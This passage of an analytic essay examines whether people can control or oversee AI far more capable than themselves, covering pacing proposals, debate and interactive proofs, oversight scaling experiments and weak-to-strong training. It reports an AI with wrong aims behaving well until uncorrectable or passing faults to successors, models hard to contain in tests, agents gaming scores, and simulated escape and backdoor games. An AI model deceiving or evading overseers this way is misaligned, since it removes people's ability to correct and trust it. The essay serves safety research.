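The ant comparison is worse because it assumes a gap so large that the weaker party can't understand there is a contest. People know they are building AI, can follow at least some explanations of what it does, and can refuse to build more of it.

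Comparisons with children are more hopeful. A baby can't outwit or overpower its parents, yet they get up at night to feed it. A much more capable party can therefore treat a weaker one well if it cares about it. But this is alignment rather than control, because the baby can't stop its parents from doing anything. The parents' affection also came from evolution and culture, not from the baby.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a less reassuring example, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can interview candidates and give them trial tasks, but a clever swindler will do as well on these as an honest manager. An AI developer has better tools than the child, including access to the AI's internal workings, but the example still shows why good behaviour under examination is weak evidence of good motives when the candidate is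 smarter than the examiner.

Civilian control of an army may be a closer parallel than any of these. Soldiers could overpower most governments. In stable democracies they obey, partly because they are trained to see obedience to civilians as part of the job, and partly because anyone planning a coup must expect other soldiers to resist. The weaker party's authority depends on the stronger party's motives and internal divisions. However, armies do sometimes seize power. Soldiers also have families and pensions that tie them to the society they serve. An AI might have no such ties, and copies of one model might be less likely than soldiers to check one another.

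### Limiting abilities and shaping motives

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided methods of control into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by confining it to a restricted environment, giving it an off switch, or setting tripwires, which are tests that shut it down if it shows signs of dangerous activity. Deliberately keeping the system less capable is another form of capability control, and OpenAI's proposed limit on the gap between AI and people is an example. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals so that it would not try to do harm even if it could.

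According to Yampolskiy, researchers generally agree that capability control is at best temporary. If a system tries to get out of its limits, the people who built them must have blocked every route, including those they haven't thought of, because the system needs only one. A more capable system can find more routes. The theorem that containment is undecidable doesn't explain why control is temporary, because it applies just as much to weak systems. Limits also make a system less useful, and every useful answer a confined system gives allows it some influence on the world.

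Motivation selection avoids a contest between the weaker and stronger parties, so most people who think control is possible rely on it more as the gap in capability grows. Everitt and Hutter argue that greater intelligence is no threat in a system that only tries to help people achieve their goals. It may even help, since a more capable system can better understand what people want. But a mistake about the system's motives also matters more when the system is more capable, and a system with the wrong motives might behave well for as long as people could still correct it.

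Russell, in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, gave two reasons for optimism. First, long before superintelligence arrives, machines could learn human values from the enormous record of what people do and how others react. Today's language models, which learned from such a record, give this prediction some support. Second, companies have strong commercial reasons to get values right, because one household robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would put the whole industry out of business. But this commercial pressure comes from failures that customers see, so it offers little protection against a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

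The two groups of methods depend on each other. An off switch is a form of capability control, but if the system can disable it, the switch works only as long as the system is willing to leave it alone. Developers can try to make the system willing to accept correction. People's control of a vastly more capable system would then be like a government's control of its army. It could be real, but it would depend on a disposition that people had to instil earlier, while they could still test it and try again. Capability control is most useful in that earlier period, when it can keep a mistake in training from becoming a disaster.

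### Using each generation to align the next

Many developers plan to instill the right motives in stages, because doing so directly in a system far beyond human understanding sounds hopeless. People would align a system slightly more capable than themselves, which would help align a slightly more capable one, and so on. Each step would involve only a small gap in ability, though the total gap could become enormous. For example, in 2023 Leike's team at OpenAI proposed building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and using it to help align superintelligence.

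The main objection is that errors accumulate. A low probability of failure in each round of self-modification is not enough, because the total probability across all rounds must also stay low. Yudkowsky, as Yampolskiy quotes him, said that one version of an impossibility proof would have to show that an AI cannot keep this total low "over many rounds of self-modification".

If each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing on the right aims to the next, independently of the others, the probability that the aims survive *n* generations is 0.99^*n*. That is 90 percent after ten generations, 61 percent after fifty and 37 percent after a hundred. For the aims to have a 99 percent chance of surviving a hundred generations, the failure rate at each step could be no higher than about one in 10,000.

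The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on how it changes from one generation to the next. If each generation is twice as good at the job as the last, so that the probability of failure halves each time, the total probability of failure never exceeds 2 percent, however long the chain. If the job gets harder faster than the systems improve, and the probability doubles each time, the aims are more likely than not to be lost within six generations. The plan therefore depends on whether skill at alignment grows faster than the difficulty of the task.

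The number of steps matters too. A system that doubled in ability with each generation, on some suitable scale, would need only ten generations to gain a thousandfold lead. Checks between generations would also help. If they caught nine out of ten failures in time for developers to try again, the failure rate per generation would fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of completing a hundred generations without an uncaught failure would rise from 37 percent to 90 percent.

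Real failures would probably not be independent, which could make the overall risk lower or higher. A sound method might work at every step, in which case most of the risk would lie in the first one or two. But a system that had acquired the wrong aims would be in charge of checking its successor, and might hide the fault or deliberately pass it on.

The economist Joshua Gans pointed out that an AI that switches on a more powerful one risks losing control of it, just as people do. An AI that cared about people would have a reason to refuse to build a successor it could not align. An AI with other aims would have the same reason for caution, but once it learned how to align a successor, it would align it with its own aims.

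### Slowing down until safeguards exist

Some defenders of control reply to the whole argument that people can decide not to build a system they can't yet control, whereas gorillas had no say in whether people would evolve. They say the gap between people and AI only has to stay small until the safeguards are ready. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says this would require developers to make progress on safety, be able to tell how dangerous a new system would be, and be able to hold back when it is too dangerous. He works at Anthropic but is giving his own views.

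In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies publicly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement they signed, warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories wanted an international effort on the grounds that no company or country wants to slow down alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures at the launch on July 28, and the number later reached 1,171.

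In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined possible US legislation and named five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

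Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Ten such waits in a row would take 20 to 30 months, during which people could examine each model before it helped make the next.

Lifland welcomed the idea but thought the wait too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimated that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland believes that making the risk very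 small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stricter domestic measure, a 15 percent cap on the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would gain about a year, which they call most likely insufficient.

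Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against waiting until a model looks dangerous before holding it back. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors under pressure to allow progress might therefore approve models on weak arguments.

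Reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI make waiting until late to slow AI development look riskier. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said some unreleased models had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

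These accounts are anonymous and give few details, although Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had postponed releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks. According to Mills, the models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, so difficulty with control can begin well before a thousandfold gap. The tests don't establish that this difficulty is permanent, because they measure only how well present methods work.

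Others object that a slowdown would help rivals. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* describes President Trump's warning that stricter safety rules could give China an advantage. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods. That would reduce the disadvantage of slowing down alone, but it would not stop a determined rival from catching up.

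David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was leading the race Amodei wanted to slow. The November plan partly answers Karpf by calling for binding law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, made the more basic criticism that Amodei asserts, but doesn't argue, that the right choices can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also encourages others to race towards something that nobody can make safe.

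Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents can attack measures no one has proposed and supporters can promise benefits that might never arrive. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but at the start of December VandeHei and Allen could point to no new laws or real enforcement.

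## Whether people can check the work of a stronger system

Any plan to hold AI back until it is safe needs somebody to judge whether a system is safe, and eventually the judges will be less capable than the system. Hunt and Yampolskiy doubt that people could verify what a superintelligence told them. But checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, and for some questions a weak checker can catch a lie by a prover with unlimited computing power.

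### Why checking can be easier than finding

At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which is 2^67 − 1. Mathematicians had known since 1876 that this number was not prime, but nobody had found its factors. Cole later said the search had taken him three years of Sundays. His audience could check the result with one long multiplication, without having his skill or knowing how he had found the factors.

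A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Cole's factors are a certificate that 2^67 − 1 is not prime. Most complexity theorists believe that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

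Many answers have no known short proof that a verifier could check. If a chess engine rates a move as best, the justification is the whole tree of possible replies, which is far too large to read. A verifier has to do more than read a proof to check an answer like that.

### An interactive proof, step by step

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover questions, some of them chosen at random. A famous example is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. The prover claims to have added up a formula's values for every combination of inputs, each 0 or 1. With 100 inputs there are about 10^30 combinations, so the verifier can't repeat the sum, but it can compute the formula's value for any single combination.

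Three inputs are enough to show the method. Take the formula

g(x, y, z) = xy + z.

Its eight values add up to 6. Suppose the prover claims that they add up to 7.

1. The verifier asks for the total as a function of x, with y and z still summed over 0 and 1. The true function is 2x + 2. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 2 and 4, which add up to 6 and would expose the lie. The prover therefore invents a function that fits, such as 3x + 2, whose values 2 and 5 add up to 7.
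2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 10. The prover must now defend a total of 32, although the true one is 22. Asked for this total as a function of y, it can't give the true answer, 20y + 1, and offers 30y + 1, because 1 + 31 = 32.
3. The verifier picks y = 4, so the prover has to defend 121, although the truth is 81. As a function of z, the true total is z + 40. The prover offers z + 60, because 60 + 61 = 121.
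4. The verifier picks z = 7, for which the prover's last function gives 67. The verifier then works out g(10, 4, 7) for itself, gets 47, and rejects the claim.

No input in g is squared, so the verifier accepts only straight lines. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line gives the true value for at most one choice of x, and the prover escapes only if the verifier happens to pick that x. If the verifier picks each number at random from a million, the prover has at most a one in a million chance of escaping in each round, and at most three in a million overall.

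Greater intelligence doesn't improve these odds, because the prover has to commit to its line before it learns the random number. With 100 inputs, the verifier needs 100 rounds and still evaluates the formula only once. Adi Shamir soon showed that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This is direct evidence that a checker doesn't have to be as capable as the system it checks. However, the question has to be in exact mathematical form, the prover must be unable to predict the random numbers, and an honest prover may need an extremely long computation.

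### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for questions in ordinary language, which people would ask a superintelligence more often than questions about sums of polynomials. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one debater might say Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem herself, because the debater who gains from it will bring it up.

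Debate can also settle questions that the judge could not work through alone. There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 78,500. She must also say how many lie below 500,000 and how many above. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After at most twenty splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

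Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom perfect debaters will reach the right answer. The proof is short, because any such problem can be rewritten in the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

A debate with perfect play settles whether Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, after which the judge H answers yes to the question q. If a single AI instead offers evidence for the judge to check, the method can settle only questions in NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge can do very little of the work, because the number of queries the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length.

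These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the primes example, Bob has to know which half contains the error, so he must be able to count primes as well as Alice can. For human judges, Irving and colleagues also rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they call an empirical matter. They worry, for example, that a judge might side with whichever debater tells her what she already believes.

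Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels, while both debaters saw the whole image. One debater named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits. With six pixels from a debate, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time, or 74.4 percent when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance. The debaters knew more than the judge but didn't reason better, so the experiment tests only part of the idea.

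### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which humans argued about physics problems before human judges. They found that the dishonest side could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a 617-digit number that cryptographers built to be extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into those below some number X and those above it, and claims that neither group contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but could say which only by making progress on factoring the number, which no one has been able to do. The dishonest debater can likewise say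 that the proof that the quick test works must contain a mistake somewhere, so the two sides look much alike to the judge. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could detect this particular trick, but they could not find a way to tell their physics examples from honest arguments.

They conclude that with debaters of limited power, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or if it would still hold with a few errors in it. Expert knowledge often can't be put in either form. A doctor may be right to be 90 percent sure of a diagnosis because she has seen thousands of patients, but be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check line by line. A superintelligence might know a great deal in this way.

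Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making debaters write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in this form can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's computation is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer protocol in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw.

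1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that subclaim down in the same way, and they continue until a person can judge what is left.

Alice earns points in proportion to the errors in Bob's estimates, but only if she correctly says whether they are too high or too low, and Bob loses whatever she earns. Suppose she claims that the 617-digit number has no factor in any of four ranges. Bob knows that there is a factor but not where, so he gives each of the four claims a one in four chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range at random, it probably contains no factor, and Bob's estimate is off by only a quarter. After another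 similar round it is off by about a sixteenth, so Alice gains very little from an error that she can't locate herself.

The main theorem, which the team corrected in July 2026 after finding an error, shows that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low score on average without using much more computation than she does. It also shows that an honest Alice can earn a higher score if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose, for example, that two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ = 4.

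If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right. People then miss a true answer but don't accept a false one, as with the cautious program checkers that may answer "don't know". How much they would miss depends on the kind of argument. Consider a proof of a million steps, every one of which has to be right. Alice can split it in half repeatedly, for twenty levels. Each split has ρ = 2, and the theorem guarantees her a reward of only 1/2^21, about one in two million. Bob's work grows with the square of the precision he needs, so detecting a reward that small would take him far more work than reading all the steps. The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on plenty of independent evidence than to long chains of reasoning. The number of subclaims must also stay small, because Bob's work contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for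 four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

### How success changes with the gap

Mathematical guarantees don't show how well actual models oversee stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with four games between a Guard, which tries to keep oversight working, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They used up to fourteen language models in both roles and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. They measured general ability by the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's.

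| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one secret opponent among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is barely better than chance. The trend was more encouraging within the range that Engels and colleagues tested, because more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a faulty program that ran. Once they had such a program, they were no better at getting it past the Guard.

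The capability gaps tested were far smaller than a factor of 1000. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, and that 274-point gap corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1. The figures for a 400-point gap, or odds of 10 to 1, are already extrapolations, and odds of 1000 to 1 would require a gap of 1,200 points. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and the Houdinis were only following instructions to play that role.

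Engels and colleagues also worked out when a chain of models, each overseeing the next, can do better than a single overseer. In the simplest case, where general ability helps both roles equally, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is

p = [1 + 10^((G/*n* − A)/400)]^(−*n*),

where G is the total gap in general ability and A is the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. Suppose that G is 1,200 points and A is 800. With a single step, oversight succeeds 9 percent of the time. Three steps raise this to 75 percent, and seven steps to 83 percent, which is about the most the formula allows. If A is zero, a single step succeeds 0.1 percent of the time and further steps don't help. A chain can thus bridge a thousandfold gap only if overseeing is much easier than evading oversight at every level. The formula also treats the steps as independent, which real failures might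 not be.

In some games, the weaker player can win however large the gap in ability. Engels and colleagues start with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then brings the count to 6, 11 and 16 on later turns cannot lose, even to a superintelligence. The verifier in the sum-check protocol is almost as secure against a stronger prover. Finding tasks like these may be more useful to overseers than trying to keep up with the system in general ability.

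### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Instead of checking every answer, developers could hope that a strong model learns what its weak supervisors mean and then goes beyond them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting small models stand in for people. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Their measure is the performance gap recovered,

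PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy that had the correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student scores 70 percent, the PGR is 0.5.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised it. The strongest student recovered about 25 percent with the weakest supervisor, and nearly 80 percent when Burns and colleagues rewarded it for keeping its confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but passing the supervision through two models of intermediate size helped. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to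 current alignment methods. They usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap on that task, and almost never more than 20 percent.

The models in this study spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute, well past a factor of 1000. But training compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do, and people could supply the correct answers to the tasks. The students had also learned from human writing, so they already had human-level knowledge to draw out. Knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to draw out, and a superhuman model that has studied people closely might imitate their mistakes more easily. Calculating the PGR also requires correct answers, which nobody would have for questions that people can't judge.

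Later theoretical work supports the view that weak labels mainly bring out what the strong model already knows. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits come from the supervisor's quality and what the training rewards. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that the benefit can collapse when the strong model sees too many weak labels, apparently because it also learns the supervisor's errors.

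*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compared humans with AI agents at finding ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion, again on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

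The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but a second method failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top ideas on Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these, but noticed them because they could read the agents' work and test it on fresh data. An eightfold difference in size is small, but the experiment still shows that the people in charge of a capable system need a score that it can't easily game.

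### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

Mathematics now offers the clearest cases of people trusting work that few of them could produce. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or an AI can write out a proof in full detail, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how clever they were or what they wanted, so the same check could be used on a proof written by a superintelligence.

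Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic recounts how hard it has been to check proofs of the theorem. A prize offered in 1908 attracted 621 wrong proofs within a year. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, a reviewer found a gap that Wiles took a year to repair. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People gave occasional advice about priorities but, according to Anthropic's technical report, wrote no Lean code beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

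Mathematicians already believed Fermat's Last Theorem, but they did not know whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth flow to "blow up", or develop an infinite value. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for the answer since 2000. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026 that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had shown that the equations can blow up in three dimensions, and Lean has checked the result.

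Computer checking also matters for human proofs that are too long for almost anyone to read. One is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Scientific American, the proof runs 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In a Lean community (2024) discussion, one contributor thought it hopeless for people to translate such a long proof into Lean, but suggested it as a challenge for AI.

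A proof checker can have faults of its own. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented an absurdly short "proof" that Lean appeared to accept. A function for splitting text gave one result by its logical definition and another when it ran as compiled code, and anything can be proved from such a contradiction. The fault lay outside the kernel, and the false proof needed an extra axiom that makes Lean accept the results of compiled code. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean developers fixed the fault within five days. Trail of Bits recommends further work on independent versions of the kernel, so that a false proof would have to exploit faults in several programs at once. A superintelligence might be very good at finding such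 faults, but people would have to defend only a small program that doesn't change while it is under attack.

### What nobody has put in formal terms

Even with a perfect proof checker, people have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they care about. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about an earlier set of AI proofs. Longer definitions leave more room for mistakes. The check is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement fits on one line, and Anthropic used another program to confirm that it matched the version in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

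Nobody has a formal definition of "good for people" or "harm". Suppose an AI designs a new pension system. It could prove that contributions will cover payments for fifty years under stated assumptions about births, wages and returns, and a proof checker could verify the proof however intelligent the AI was. But the proof wouldn't show whether the assumptions will hold, whether the young and the old would share the burden fairly, or whether people would be glad of the change. A formal definition of fairness would allow the checker to verify fairness too, but people would first have to agree that the definition captured what they meant.

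Debate needs no such definition, because it reduces a dispute to points that a person can judge. Its guarantees depend on the person judging those points correctly. That is a reasonable assumption if the point is whether a number is prime or whether a passport will arrive in time. But if the point is whether a longer life is worth giving up some freedom, two careful judges may disagree, and the same judge may answer differently after another year of thought.

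## How small differences in assumptions can change the conclusions of reflection

A judge who changes her mind after a year of thought may have corrected a mistake, or she may have been swayed by a book she happened to read. Step 4 of the case extends this worry to a superintelligence, which might reason its way to very different values because of a tiny difference in its starting assumptions. If so, developers who gave a system almost the right values would know little about the values it would end up with.

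The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described many ways in which reflection could go in different directions, in an essay about what people should value. One of his examples is a man called Giovanni, who has three intuitions:

- (a) Letting a child drown in order to save an expensive suit is wrong.
- (b) Buying a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child is permissible.
- (c) There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

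Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Carlsmith's Giovanni would give up (c). Suppose instead that he weights each intuition by how firmly he holds it and drops the weakest. With weights of 0.50 for (a), 0.49 for (b) and 0.55 for (c), he drops (b) and concludes that he has a duty to donate. If the weight of (b) rises by 0.02, to 0.51, he drops (a) instead and concludes that he may let the child drown.

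These weights are invented, and almost everyone holds (a) far more firmly than the other two. With (a) at 0.95, Giovanni will always save the child. But he will still drop (b) if its weight is 0.49, and (c) if that weight rises above 0.55. So a fairly small difference decides whether he owes his money to distant children, a question philosophers have argued about for half a century.

Dropping the weakest belief is a crude version of a method that many philosophers use. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun and Betz, 2025) describes how a person starts with some views on a subject and tries to systematise them in a theory or a few principles. Where the views and principles conflict, the person repeatedly adjusts one or the other until they fit. Philosophers call the end state reflective equilibrium. The method doesn't specify whether to adjust the views or the principles, and this causes much of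 the disagreement about where reflection leads.

### Thresholds, path dependence and sensitive dependence

The claim that reflection is hypersensitive to its starting point combines three different ideas, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

Giovanni's case is an example of a threshold, where a small change matters only if two weights are nearly equal. If (b) had a weight of 0.30, raising it to 0.32 would change nothing. If someone drew all three weights at random between 0 and 1, the two lowest would be within 0.02 of each other, which I'll call a close call, about 6 percent of the time (1 − 0.98³). But a mind that had to settle a hundred unrelated conflicts of this kind could expect about six close calls, and the chance of having none would be well under 1 percent. Most of its conclusions would not depend on a small difference, but at least one almost certainly would, and so would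 its values as a whole.

Path dependence means that the end point depends on the order of the steps. Suppose Giovanni ignores weights and considers his three intuitions one at a time, accepting each unless it contradicts the ones he has already accepted. He will accept whichever two come first and reject the third. Across the six possible orders, he rejects each intuition twice.

Acquired tastes also work like this. Many people dislike beer at first. Someone who keeps drinking it may come to enjoy it and be glad they persisted, while someone who gives up after one glass never misses it. Carlsmith describes a more elaborate case, in which a person falls in love with someone who admires the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. He thinks a similar accident might affect even a mind that eventually reads every book, because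 what it reads first could change how it responds to the rest.

Computer models show that the conclusions reached through reflective equilibrium can depend on choices made along the way (path dependence). Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated agents who each start with a rule and refine it as new cases come up. When the rule conflicts with an intuition about a case, an agent can ignore the intuition, set the case aside for later, change the rule, or change how closely a case has to match it. Suppose two agents start with the same views and meet the same conflict. If one ignores the intuition and the other changes the rule, both have applied the method correctly, but they may never agree again.

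Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that every agent would reach an equilibrium, but the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. Giving the agents the same initial rules, the same intuitions and similar ways of handling conflicts limited the divergence but did not rule it out. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that when real communities agree, this is probably because their members talk to one another, which the simulated agents did not do.

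Another formal model, by Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun, lets an agent see all the relevant sentences at once and favours theories that explain a lot with a few principles. Its simulations have produced more agreement. Hundreds of starting points typically led to only about twenty end points, probably because few simple theories explain a lot. Yet for every sentence in the model, some end points included it and others included its negation. The amount of agreement such a model produces depends partly on how much weight its designers give to simplicity, which is itself a starting assumption.

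Sensitive dependence, which limits how far ahead weather can be forecast, is a stronger condition than either of these because small differences have to keep growing. In Giovanni's case, the difference of 0.02 produces one jump and then has no further effect. To show that reflection is chaotic, somebody would have to start many reasoners from almost identical views, measure how far apart they were after each round of thought, and find that the differences grew exponentially. Nobody has established whether such differences would grow or shrink, for people or for AI.

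When a reader asked Carlsmith about this, he called it an empirical question and tentatively guessed that individual deliberators would show "a fair amount of sensitivity to initial conditions". His guess leaves open whether that sensitivity would come from chaos or from thresholds.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres will end up near each other, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People today have done very little moral reflection, so their present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more.

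The comparison is a good one, but it describes something much milder than chaos. The gap between two walkers whose directions differ by one degree grows only in proportion to the distance, and is about 1.7 miles after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe reflection as an at least partly random walk. If each walker turned in a random direction after every metre, they would typically be less than 600 metres apart after walking 100 miles. Two reasoners on such a walk would diverge even if they started with exactly the same views, because the cause would be chance events along the way rather than a difference in assumptions. Knowing an AI's starting values more precisely would therefore not help anyone predict that kind of divergence in its eventual values.

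### Choosing how to reflect

So far only Giovanni's intuitions or their order have varied, while his method of reflection has stayed the same. But someone also has to choose the method, and most of Carlsmith's essay is about the problems this causes.

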